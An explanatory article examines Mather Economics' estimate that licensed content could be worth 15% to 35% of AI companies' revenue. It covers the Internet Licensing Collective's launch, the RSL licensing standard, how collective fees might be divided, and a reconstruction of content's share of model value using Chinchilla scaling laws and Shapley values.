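# The Mather Economics estimate of the market for collective AI content licensing

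## The estimate, its source and the launch it accompanied

AI companies use very large amounts of other people's writing, and most owners of that writing are paid nothing. A few large publishers have signed their own deals. Another option is a collective licence, in which a body acting for many rights holders negotiates one agreement that lets a buyer use all their content. The music business has worked this way for decades. ASCAP, for example, an American society of songwriters and music publishers, collects fees from businesses that play its members' songs and shares the money among the members.

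On 12 November 2026 Mather Economics, an Atlanta firm that advises publishers on pricing, estimated that licensed content could be worth 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It also projected that revenue from collective licensing could, within three years, exceed what U.S. display advertising earned in 2025. Display advertising means banners and similar formats beside online content, as distinct from search advertising.

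The estimate came out on the day the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) launched. The ILC is a nonprofit that licenses web content to AI companies on behalf of publishers. It was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a machine-readable standard that websites use to state the terms on which AI systems may use their content. According to the launch release, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms back the ILC, and Yahoo is its first commercial licensee, for an AI answer tool called Scout.

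### What AI companies use content for

Training means fitting a model's parameters to a large body of text or other data. Suppose a developer includes twenty years of a newspaper's football reports in the training data. The model can then write a passable match report, and often name the winner of a particular final, without retrieving any of the articles. Nobody can trace each sentence it writes back to a particular article.

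Grounding means retrieving current documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. For example, if someone asks who is ahead in tonight's election and the model's training ended months ago, the system fetches a page of results from the Associated Press and composes the answer from it. The operator can log which page the system fetched and how the system used it, and the ILC's rules for dividing money draw on that kind of record. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) highlights a passage from the trade publication Digiday that contrasts an AI product that only checks a fact against a publisher's content with one that displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press. The fact check might earn the publisher less.

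Publishers want payment for both uses now because their older bargain with search engines is failing. Search engines copied a little of each page and sent back readers, who earned the publisher money through advertising or subscriptions. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, called this the web's "implied contract" in an article from the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. An AI answer often leaves the reader with no reason to click. In the Institute's research, only a third of users said they consistently follow the source links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) cites another of the Institute's figures, a 33% fall in referrals from Google worldwide.

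Individual deals have not filled the gap. John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, told a webinar that compensation was "effectively zero" for most publishers (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). Large agreements also seemed to be slowing by October, although some buyers had begun to pay for content that appears in answers (Pachal, 2026, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*). Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) warns that prices and deal structures may become hard to change once the industry settles into them, so publishers who expect this will want a high figure in circulation early.

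### The stated method

The fullest public description of Mather's report is in Digiday's article on the launch, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), which describes the method in one sentence. Mather used the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and its own economic model, which incorporates scaling laws for training data. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size and the amount of training data.

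So the estimate has at least two inputs, a sum of money and a share to apply to it. The share presumably comes from the scaling laws, since they describe how much a model improves when its developer adds data. This is an inference, but scaling laws have no other obvious use in an economic model of content.

If it is right, the evidence does not quite match the product, because scaling laws concern training, while the licence that the ILC has actually sold covers the use of content in Scout's answers, which is mostly grounding. A publisher's archive might add very little to a model that has already processed trillions of words, but a correct answer about this morning's events depends entirely on that publisher's report from this morning. Conversely, a large archive of old reference articles may be useful in training but seldom retrieved. A share estimated for one use cannot be applied to the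 other without a further argument, and the one-sentence description contains none.

The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a convenient base for the estimate because both companies earn their money from AI products. For Google or Microsoft, someone would first have to decide how much of the revenue counts as AI revenue. Yahoo, the only confirmed licensee, is more like Google, since Scout is one product within a much larger business. Guaglione reports that Yahoo's fee depends on "demand-side revenue" and that Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo pays, so the public can't use this contract to check the 15% or the 35%.

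### Mather Economics and its interests

Matt Lindsay, an economist with a doctorate from the University of Georgia, founded and runs Mather. He began his career at the parcel company UPS, where he measured price elasticity, or how much demand falls when a price rises. Mather Economics' *Matt Lindsay*, a page on the firm's site, lists Gannett, Tribune, McClatchy and Dow Jones among the clients for whom he has developed pricing strategies and predictive models, along with Coca-Cola, The Home Depot and the Georgia Lottery. Grady Newsource's *The Lead*, a podcast from the University of Georgia's journalism school, puts the number of client brands at more than 700, including Hearst, The Wall Street Journal and CNBC. Mather's services include software that decides when to show a reader a paywall, and help with subscription prices and cancellations.

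Mather has expertise in what people will pay for journalism, but that expertise is based on a kind of evidence that does not yet exist for AI licensing. Lindsay told Medill Magazine (2020) that his firm runs A-B tests of the tactics it recommends. A publisher can offer one price to some subscribers and another to the rest, then count how many in each group leave. A collective licence with one customer and a secret fee cannot be tested this way. Mather had to work from a model of how AI systems improve with data, which is very different from the evidence it usually uses.

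The firm also has ties to the seller. Before the report appeared, the RSL Collective hired Lindsay to develop a pricing structure for content that AI companies license, according to Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, which described the work as still in progress. Some of Mather's clients are also on the selling side. Lindsay named Gannett, now USA Today Co., as a client in 2020, and the company joined the collective in the months after RSL launched in September 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*. It remains unclear whether the ILC or its members commissioned the November report, paid for it or supplied data to it.

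The collective chose to seek a share of revenue, and announced a very large total, before the public saw any estimate of how big that share should be. In late 2025 Leeds told Digiday that the collective had hired an economist, whom the article does not name, to work out a revenue model. He expected it to be a percentage of revenue with some minimum thresholds. In April 2026 Veseling quoted Boyden calling AI licensing "a $100 billion opportunity for publishers", and reported that the collective believed it could take a percentage of what AI companies earn from their products and earmark it for content. The Mather report followed seven months later.

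These ties do not make the estimate wrong. Sellers often hire pricing consultants, and a consultant who wants repeat business has reason to avoid a price that no buyer will accept. But building such a model involves many choices, and the ties all favor a higher figure. In late 2025 Leeds described the collective as still signing up publishers before it approached AI companies. By November 2026 it had begun to sell. A figure like 35% gives publishers a reason to join and gives the collective an opening position with buyers. Readers should treat it as they would a valuation from the seller's surveyor.

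### Three readings of the percentage

"15% to 35% of AI company revenue" can mean at least three things, which can differ widely: how much content contributes to that revenue, how much AI companies would be willing to pay for the content, or how much publishers would receive.

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100, and without any of the publishers' content its products would be worse and revenue would drop to $70. The content then contributes $30. But the company has an outside option, meaning what it can do if no deal is reached. It can use free text, content from publishers with whom it has separate contracts, and models it has already trained. If these would keep revenue at $90, its willingness to pay, the most it would pay for a deal, is $10, or somewhat less if serving the extra customers costs money. If the two sides settle at $6 and the collective keeps a tenth for its running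 costs, publishers receive $5.40.

The figures of 30, 10 and 5.4 per cent are all correct for the same company, and any of them could appear in a headline as the value of content to AI.

Press accounts use the estimate to describe both what publishers would receive and what AI companies would spend. Guaglione writes that collective licensing "could generate publisher compensation equal to 15% to 35% of AI company revenue", but the same sentence also calls this a potential market, which is normally measured by what buyers spend. In Japan, 久遠 (2026) reports in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* that the collective licensing market corresponds to 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and does not equate that sum with publishers' income. According to the same article, the ILC says it will hold its operating costs to 10% or less, so the difference between spending and receipts is modest. If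 AI companies spent 15% to 35% of their revenue, publishers would still get at least 13.5% to 31.5%.

The larger gap is between what publishers' content contributes to AI models and what AI companies would pay for it, and the reported method mainly addresses the contribution. A scaling law relates data to model error and doesn't account for buyers, competing sources of text or court rulings. To estimate "publisher compensation", Mather must have either assumed what share of the contributed value AI companies would pay or treated all of it as payable. Its economic model may well include an assumption about that share, since Guaglione describes the scaling laws as only one part of the model.

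The looser phrase, that licensed content "could be worth" 15% to 35% of revenue, most naturally describes willingness to pay, because something is worth to a buyer what the buyer would pay for it. The phrase does not support a forecast of publishers' income. Based on public information, the most defensible reading is that the range estimates what content contributes, and is therefore close to the most that AI companies would pay. This reading is also a reconstruction, and Mather's full model could show that it is wrong.

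久遠 also calls the estimate a 独自分析, meaning Mather's own or original analysis. The term may be translated into English as "independent analysis", which would be misleading given Lindsay's work for the collective.

### What a check of the estimate would need

Guaglione introduces the report without a title or a named author, and a one-sentence method leaves out most of what an outsider would need to reproduce the result. The gaps that matter most are these:

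- **The formula.** Researchers have fitted more than one scaling law, and the share that comes out depends on which one Mather used and with what constants. It depends also on how a lower error turns into higher revenue, which no scaling law specifies.
- **The comparison.** Content might be measured against having no data at all, or against the best data that a company could get without the licence. The first gives a much larger share.
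- **Whose content it is.** Training data includes books, computer code and forum posts as well as journalism. The collective's supporters are a varied group, with Reddit and Wikipedia among them, but they do not own everything that a model learns from. A share for all training data is not a share for the ILC's members.
- **The width of the range.** The upper figure is more than twice the lower. The reason might be uncertainty about the formula, different kinds of AI product, or different outcomes in bargaining.
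- **Growth and uptake.** A projection three years out needs a forecast of AI revenue and an assumption about how many companies take the licence. It also needs a view on whether the law will oblige them to.
- **The yardstick.** Neither Guaglione nor 久遠 attaches a year to the comparison with display advertising. Against the 2025 total, AI revenue has a fixed mark to pass. Against the display market as it will stand in three years, the mark moves.

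## How a collective licence works and how its money is divided

The ILC's licence starts with a file on a publisher's website. For about thirty years, sites have used a short text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and AI companies, which pages to leave alone. The file can allow or refuse a visit, but it cannot state a price or set different rules for different uses of a page. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the RSL Collective's written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in January 2026, explains that publishers object because AI summaries now appear inside ordinary search results. A publisher that blocks a crawler to stay out of the summaries may therefore disappear from the search results too.

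RSL adds the missing terms to the file. The RSL Collective's *The Collective Rights Platform for the AI-first Internet* includes a sample of about ten lines that covers every page on the site, permits all AI uses, and links to the collective's licence as the terms of payment. An AI company whose crawler reads those lines knows that it may use the pages if it holds that licence.

Publishers can choose other terms. According to the RSL Collective's launch release, *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025), a site can offer its pages free, in return for credit, or by subscription. It can also charge each time a crawler copies a page or each time an AI system uses the page in a response. Version 1.0 of the standard, released in December 2025, lets a site accept ordinary search while refusing AI search, and lets noncommercial sites ask for a contribution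 in money or in kind. Terms can also differ by country and by type of user, so a publisher could charge companies but not schools.

Crawlers can ignore a file of terms, so publishers depend on companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for site owners and can block crawlers. Boyden told Veseling that all three have agreed to use RSL when they check crawlers. The RSL Collective's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025) quotes a Cloudflare executive as saying that its customers' sites process more than a billion payment requests a day, using a standard web code that means "payment required". This figure counts demands for payment and does not show how many crawlers pay.

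RSL also cannot establish who wrote a page. The collective's evidence to the Lords compares RSL with a dozen or so other standards and marks it "No" for authenticity, the ability to verify that content is genuine or trace its origin. A site that copies a wire service's story can attach licence terms to it as easily as the wire service can. Anyone who pays out money based on these files will need another way to check ownership.

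### Joining the collective

A publisher can post RSL terms and collect its own payments without joining the collective. If it joins, the collective also negotiates on its behalf. Membership is free, and a publisher may join one month and leave the next. Members can still sign their own deals with AI companies. Like ASCAP, the collective covers its costs from the licence money it handles.

Members also choose which licences to accept, 久遠 reports. *AI Licensing 101* (2025), a handout from the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' trade body, calls this kind of arrangement a voluntary collective licence. The collective negotiates rates and terms, and in some cases owners opt in afterwards. The alternative is a statutory licence, under which a government sets the terms and owners cannot refuse. A company that signs with the ILC gets content only from the members who accepted its particular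 licence, which may not be all of them.

The membership has grown quickly, although the published figures count different things. The collective and the standard launched together on 10 September 2025 with 13 named supporters of both, including Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc. and Ziff Davis. Later that year Leeds told Digiday that the collective had over 50 partners. By 10 December more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL, including the Associated Press and The Guardian. The figure given at the ILC's launch in November 2026 was more than 3,000.

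The December figure includes technology companies and counts endorsements of a free standard, which do not commit anyone to sell anything through the collective. The November figure includes brands, and one large publisher may own dozens of them. The two figures therefore do not show that membership rose sixtyfold in a year.

### The blanket fee and the Yahoo agreement

The buyer pays a blanket fee, a single payment for access to a whole catalogue rather than a price per work. This appeals to AI companies because it is convenient. Boyden's pitch was that one deal with the collective replaces 100,000 separate ones.

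The RSL Collective's earlier *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators* promises a different scheme, in which publishers receive a royalty each time a work helps to generate an AI output. The buyer's bill rises with every use, so the buyer has a reason to use less content or to underreport its use. A blanket fee removes that reason, because once Yahoo has paid, further retrievals add nothing to its licence fees. The record of use only determines how the collective splits the money. Leeds called the ILC's allocation rules "incentive-aligned" in the launch release quoted by Schwartz, and this may be part of what he meant. In exchange, publishers give up a fixed price per use.

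Neither Leeds nor Yahoo has publicly defined the "demand-side revenue" used to calculate Yahoo's fee. In online advertising, the demand side is the advertisers, so the fee is probably based on what they spend on Scout. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from subscribers and business customers, so a contract with either would need a different definition.

Leeds also told Guaglione that "as the revenue scales, the percentage scales", which he said would leave room for new companies to enter the market. He may have meant that the rate rises as a licensee grows, as in a progressive income tax, or only that the same rate brings in more money from a larger company. If the rate rises, the Mather estimate would apply less widely, because a percentage that suits OpenAI and Anthropic would be too high for smaller licensees.

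Yahoo is also an unusual first customer. It supported the collective from the first day, and a Yahoo employee, Stephane Koenig, sat on the committee that steers the RSL standard. Yahoo is also a publisher, with its own news and finance pages. The agreement shows that the ILC can draft a licence that a company will sign, but it is much weaker evidence of what an AI company with no stake in the collective would pay.

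### Dividing the fee

Leeds compares the ILC to Spotify, but says that digital content varies much more than music. "A song is a song is a song", he told Guaglione. The collective therefore had to write its own rules with its publishers. The rules take account of how an AI product uses the content, whether for grounding, retrieval or display in the answer, and of whether the answer credits the publisher, according to the passage from Guaglione that Deck highlighted. Election results that are displayed and credited could therefore earn more than a fact check.

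This rule makes sense for two reasons, though both are inferences and not the ILC's own account. An answer that displays a publisher's detailed results gives the reader most of what the page offers, so the publisher probably loses the visit, while a fact check replaces much less of the page. Copyright also protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a company that only checks a date needs a licence less than one that reproduces a paragraph.

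The ILC's rules pay a publisher more when an answer credits it, which is harder to explain. RSL lets a site accept credit as a form of payment, which suggests that a credited publisher could manage with less money. One possible reason for the ILC's approach is that a publisher can see its name in an answer and compare that with its statement from the collective, whereas an uncredited fact check appears only in the licensee's own records.

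Suppose, for example, that an AI answer tool earns $100 million in a year and its owner pays the collective 10% of that, or $10 million. The collective keeps a tenth of the payment for its costs, the most that the ILC says it will keep, and divides the remaining $9 million among three publishers. A use earns one point if the tool only checks a fact against a page, two points if the page supplies material for an answer without credit, and five if the answer displays the content and names the publisher. Of these numbers, only the ceiling on costs comes from the ILC.

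| Publisher | Uses in the year | Points per use | Total points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire service | 1 million, displayed and credited | 5 | 5 million | $5 million |
| Recipe site | 1 million, uncredited | 2 | 2 million | $2 million |
| Local newspaper | 2 million, fact checks only | 1 | 2 million | $2 million |

Each point is worth $1. The local newspaper earns less than half as much as the wire service, even though the tool used the newspaper twice as often.

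Suppose the tool uses all three publishers' content twice as often the next year and still earns $100 million. There are now 18 million points worth 50 cents each, and nobody's payment changes. If only the recipe site's uses double, its payment rises to about $3.3 million, while the wire service's falls to about $4.1 million and the newspaper's to about $1.6 million. The publishers are competing for shares of a sum that grows only if the licensee's revenue or the rate rises.

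New members have the same effect. Each one whose pages the tool uses adds points and makes everyone else's worth less, unless the bigger catalogue persuades buyers to pay a higher rate or improves the product enough to bring in more revenue. Members can also increase their share of a fixed pool by inflating their own use, for instance by publishing thousands of thin pages written to match common questions. The collective will have to police this as well as the buyers' records. The RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet* lists usage tracking and audits of licensees among the collective's services to members. In the example, the 10% ceiling leaves the collective $1 million a year, which is not a lot for negotiating licences, auditing buyers and distributing payments to thousands of publishers. The collective will find it easier to stay under the ceiling if large AI companies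 sign.

### Whether a collective can license training data

The whole example depends on a count of uses, which grounding produces but training does not. Partly for that reason, some scholars think collective licensing cannot work for training. The law professor Matthew Sag argues this at length in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025). He believes that training should generally qualify as fair use, the U.S. doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment, but here he argues that licensing it collectively is impractical.

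A leading model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so adding or removing one book or post makes almost no difference to it. Negotiating for a single work would cost more than the work is worth, so a developer can deal only with owners of large collections. There are few such owners, and they don't own enough. Sag and a co-author calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its 2024 model, Llama 3. A model trained only on the Times would also lack the variety that a general-purpose model needs.

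A collective would replace millions of negotiations with one deal. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, accepts that pooling rights would lower the cost of reaching agreements but still expects significant hurdles. Sag considers the division of the money the decisive one. ASCAP can pay songwriters because there is data on which songs get played. To save on administration, it doesn't send cheques to members who have earned less than $100, or direct deposits to those who have earned less than $1. Nobody can reliably tell which books or articles shaped a model's answer, so a collective for training data would have to split its income equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone whose social media posts ended up in the data. Most shares would be too small to send. Sag thinks the scheme would resemble a tax, or the old trade in indulgences, more than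 any existing collective licence in the United States.

The last step depends on how much money there is to share. Sag suggests that there might be millions or even hundreds of millions of owners. If 100 million owners shared $1 billion, each would get $10, which is too little for ASCAP to pay by cheque but enough for it to pay by direct deposit. But finding 100 million people and confirming what each of them wrote would probably cost more than $10 per person, so his conclusion holds for individuals.

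A collective could also divide its income unequally. Collectives have long paid out money without complete records. ALCS (2026), the distribution rules of Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, covers fees from abroad for copies made accessible to disabled readers. The society divides these fees using survey or other data from the foreign body that collected them or, if there is no data, on whatever "clear and equitable basis" its board decides. A collective for training data could divide its income by the amount of text each member supplied, or reuse the records from grounding. Payment by volume would reward members for padding their text, and grounding records would favour recent news over reference archives that may have contributed more to the model's training. A collective could pay its members on either basis, but it could not show that the payments matched what each work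 contributed.

The coverage objection is weaker against the ILC than it first appears. Sag argues that licences cannot replace fair use as the source of training data, but a developer could license some of its data and rely on fair use or the public domain for the rest. Sag grants that access to the Times may be worth paying for. A collective that includes large platforms also has far more text than any newspaper. The RSL Collective says that its supporters account for billions of pages. If three billion pages averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would hold three trillion tokens before duplicates and low-quality text were removed, a fifth of what Llama 3 used.

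Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. Sag explains that users give Reddit permission to pass their posts on, but Reddit could never sue an AI company for infringing the users' copyright. Reddit can sell reliable access to the posts, which may be worth a good deal because a crawler can break whenever a website changes its layout. But selling access is different from selling permission to use a work that the seller owns.

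Supporters of collective licensing answer that this market already exists. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American collective, said in a presentation to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, that it offers one licence for training AI systems and another for companies' internal use. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, consider collectives "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from AI, and Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, make a similar case. The Center publishes Gervais and Finlay's paper on its own site, so the paper is partly a seller's case for its own product. Sag doubts that the Center has the owners' permission to sell the licences it offers.

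A British scheme avoids that doubt by asking publishers to opt in. Publishers' Licensing Services, a nonprofit, opened it in March 2026 to publishers of books, magazines, news and academic work, and plans an online store of content that AI companies can use for both training and grounding, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*. But opting in makes the coverage problem worse, because the store will hold only what publishers choose to add. A government could fill the gap with a statutory licence, though the News/Media Alliance describes these as "generally disfavored". AI companies may not sign up either, as Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* pointed out while the British licence was still in development, and OpenAI maintains that the law already allows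 it to train on content from the internet.

### Why grounding is easier

Most of these difficulties disappear when an AI system looks something up. Sag asked the chatbot Claude why a court had ruled that Google would not have to sell its Chrome browser, and Claude retrieved and summarised about a dozen news articles. An answer like this needs a dozen relevant pages rather than 15 trillion tokens, and it would be hardly any worse if three of the publishers refused a licence. Sag accepts that there is a case for licensing such uses, because the answers often quote or closely paraphrase the retrieved material and may infringe copyright.

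Payment by use already exists in AI licensing. Digiday reports that ProRata, an AI startup, pays half of its revenue to publishers according to how often its answers use their content. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* finds that smaller publishers' royalties come from retrieval in companies' internal AI tools, and gives the example of Factiva, a Dow Jones news database that runs a marketplace of content licensed for AI.

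A retrieval log solves only part of the tracing problem, because it shows which pages the system fetched but not which of them changed the answer. Suppose one of the dozen articles on the Chrome ruling came from a reporter in the courtroom and the other eleven were rewrites of it. The system could have dropped any one of the rewrites without making the answer worse, yet all twelve earn the same under a simple count. Paying extra to credited sources helps only if the system credits the original. News agencies and investigative teams have the most to lose from a simple count, since so many other outlets repeat their work.

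If the Mather percentage comes from scaling laws, it measures value added in training, where nobody can count uses. Some of that value may be real even though no collective that pays by use could capture it.

### Publishers and authors

In the worked example, the wire service receives $5 million, but its reporters may receive none of it. Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper about this gap on 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the paper in detail in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

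Izyumenko is responding to politicians and industry groups who defend AI payments as a human right of creators. In March 2026, for example, the European Parliament called the widespread violation of copyright by AI providers a violation of creators' fundamental rights. She replies that this human right is different from copyright. A 1966 United Nations covenant protects authors' interests in their own works, while copyright is property that authors routinely sign over to a publisher, record label or film studio. When an AI company pays the copyright owner, as it does under the EU's present rules, the money may therefore go to a business that did not create the work. Stronger copyright would increase that payment without necessarily helping the author.

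She is writing about European law, but the same reasoning applies to the ILC, which pays whoever holds the rights. In principles published when it was still the RSL Collective, it promised control, representation and royalties to "all content owners". Boyden told publishers in April that the licence money would go to "the publishers who created the content", though publishers are not always the creators.

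A publisher and its authors are sometimes the same people. Adam and Joanne Gallagher run the recipe site Inspired Taste and supported the collective at its launch through Raptive, a company that represents independent sites. If they own what they publish, a payment to the site is a payment to its authors, minus anything Raptive keeps. A newspaper normally owns what its staff write, so a payment to the newspaper isn't automatically a payment to them. Medium's chief executive, Tony Stubblebine, said at the same launch that AI companies that train on "our writers' work" need to pay for it, but Medium would decide how much of a payment to pass on to those writers.

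Other collectives represent authors separately. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* reports that ALCS helped develop the British scheme with the publishers' body and the Copyright Licensing Agency. ALCS pays writers directly, and under its rules a sole author receives the full sum allocated to a work. Its involvement means that someone is bargaining for authors, though it does not determine how an AI fee would be divided between authors and publishers.

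The legal scholar Christophe Geiger would rather have the law decide. He proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment for commercial AI training that goes directly to authors, according to Infojustice, a site on copyright policy. Europe already has such payments for other uses, and some split the money equally between authors and producers. Izyumenko considers two remedies, a general levy on AI to fund culture and a legal right to a payment for each creator, and finds a weakness in both. The levy's weakness is probably that the fund could support artists whose work no model has ever used. The problem with paying each creator is that the individual payments can be small. If the wire service in the example had to give half of its $5 million to 1,000 reporters, each would get $2,500 a year.

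## How scaling laws can assign a share of a model's value to content

Before a collective can divide any money, someone has to decide how much an AI company should pay. That decision can be based on the content share, the fraction of an AI product's value or revenue that comes from the content it uses. Mather has disclosed only that its economic model incorporates scaling laws, so any fuller account of how it reached 15% to 35% is a reconstruction. But the scaling laws are public, so anyone can work out how much of a content share calculation can be based on them and what has to be assumed.

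### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test its findings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because human writing can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the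 data grows.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. The penalty for its limited size is therefore 0.083, the penalty for limited data is 0.163, and the loss is 1.937, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The table shows the effect of training a model of the same size on less text.

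| Training data | Penalty for limited data | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 1.937 | none |
| 1.26 trillion (a tenth removed) | 0.168 | 1.942 | 0.005 |
| 700 billion (half removed) | 0.198 | 1.972 | 0.035 |
| 140 billion (nine tenths removed) | 0.311 | 2.084 | 0.148 |

Removing half the data raises the loss by 1.8%. Removing 90% raises it by 7.6% and lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 14% to 12%. Equating loss with value would suggest that most of the text was nearly worthless.

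The constants are less certain than you might assume from their decimal places. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper, fitted the formula again and got different values. With their values, removing nine tenths of the data raises the loss by about 0.10 instead of 0.15.

### The last token and the whole corpus

Under the formula, removing nine tenths of the data raises the loss by 0.148, compared with about 0.04 if every tenth mattered equally. The increase is larger because each successive tenth is taken from a smaller stock of text. With diminishing returns like these, the value of a corpus depends heavily on whether one prices its last token or all of it.

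Economists call the effect of the last unit its marginal value. At 1.4 trillion tokens, one more token lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 3 × 10^-14. A buyer who paid for the whole corpus at that rate would be paying for a 0.046 reduction in loss, which is less than a third of the increase in loss from removing nine tenths of the corpus.

A single publisher's content has a tiny marginal value. Sag's figure of 316,000 years for The New York Times to write Llama 3's training data implies that the newspaper produces about 47 million tokens a year. A century of the Times would be about 0.03% of what Meta used. By the Chinchilla formula, removing that century of text would raise the loss of a model of Llama 3's size by less than 0.00001. The same calculation would give a tiny value for nearly every publisher, yet a model trained without any of them would be much worse. This is probably the best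 economic argument for a collective, since only a group can base its claim on the combined value of its members' content.

But the formula can't give the value of the whole corpus either. As D approaches zero, the penalty B/D^β grows without limit. With a single token of training data, the formula gives a loss above 400, although random guessing among 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only about 10.4. Anyone valuing the whole corpus has to choose a more sensible starting point, such as random guessing or a model that uses only free text.

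A second problem with removing all the data is that no model can exist without it, so this test assigns data 100% of the value. The test would assign the same share to chips and to engineers. Making the shares add up to 100% requires a rule for dividing credit among inputs that are each indispensable, and no scaling law contains such a rule.

### From loss to revenue

Customers pay for answers or working code, not for a lower loss, so the next step requires an assumption about how a model's usefulness depends on its loss.

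One assumption is that usefulness rises linearly as loss falls from the level of random guessing to that of the present model. Training reduced Chinchilla's loss by about 8.4 from random guessing, and losing nine tenths of the data would reverse 0.148 of that reduction, or less than 2%. Another assumption is that usefulness depends only on the avoidable loss, the part above E, and doubles each time that loss halves. Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.247. It would rise to 0.282 with half the data and to 0.394 with a tenth, so usefulness would fall by 12% and 37% respectively.

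The second pair of numbers is similar to Mather's 15% to 35%, but this is not evidence that Mather used a similar method, because the result depends so heavily on the choice of conversion. The same change in loss produced 2% under one assumption and 37% under the other, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

Real products suggest that neither assumption is reliable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who led a well-known early paper on scaling laws, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities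 for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss.

A share calculated from loss alone therefore leaves out part of what customers pay for, and publishers have a weaker claim to a skill that a model learned by practising on a developer's own exercises. Publishers can reply by citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, o3 could only practise so productively because it had already been trained on so much text, and the text also deserves some credit for the 22 points, though nobody knows how much.

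Converting usefulness to revenue requires another assumption, and the simplest is that revenue changes in proportion to usefulness. If one developer lost nine tenths of its text while its rivals kept theirs, a model that is 37% less useful might lose nearly all its revenue, because customers can switch to a better product in an afternoon. If every developer lost the same text at once, customers would have no better product to switch to, and revenue might fall by much less than 37%. Anyone estimating content's share of revenue has to specify which situation they mean. The first is closer to what an AI company faces when deciding about a licence, and the second is closer to a forecast for the whole industry.

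The last step narrows the estimate from all the training data to the licensed part. Suppose five owners each hold a fifth of Chinchilla's data and one of them is a collective. (RSL's supporters might hold about a fifth of what Llama 3 used, on a generous count of their pages.) The value assigned to the collective's text depends on the order in which the owners' text is added. Under the avoidable-loss assumption, a model trained on the other four owners' text reaches 96% of its full usefulness, so the collective's text contributes 4% if it is added last. If it is added first, it contributes 73%, because the model reaches that level on the collective's fifth alone.

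Game theory offers a compromise called the Shapley value, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies to training data. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the sources could be added. The shares always sum to the total, and owners who contribute equally receive equal amounts. In the example, each owner gets 20%.

That 20% assumes that all of the model's usefulness comes from data and none from chips or staff. If the rule instead treats data, chips and engineers as three indispensable inputs, each gets a third, and the collective's fifth of the data share is about 7% of the total. Adding a fourth input, such as electricity, lowers it to 5%. The result depends on how many inputs are counted, which shows why *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda, lists estimating data's contribution to production among the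 field's open problems.

### Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact answer requires a training run for every combination of sources, which means more than a billion runs for only 30 sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the computation by sampling 64 random orders and training small stand-in models. Still, critics of paying for data have long argued that working out what each piece is worth would cost more than the piece itself.

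In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Weyl and the computer scientist Castro Fernandez argue that every time AI companies train a model, they already produce the two things they need to price content. One is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text, which shows what each source is worth relative to the others. The other is scaling laws, which together with economic theory show what share of the model's total value comes from training data.

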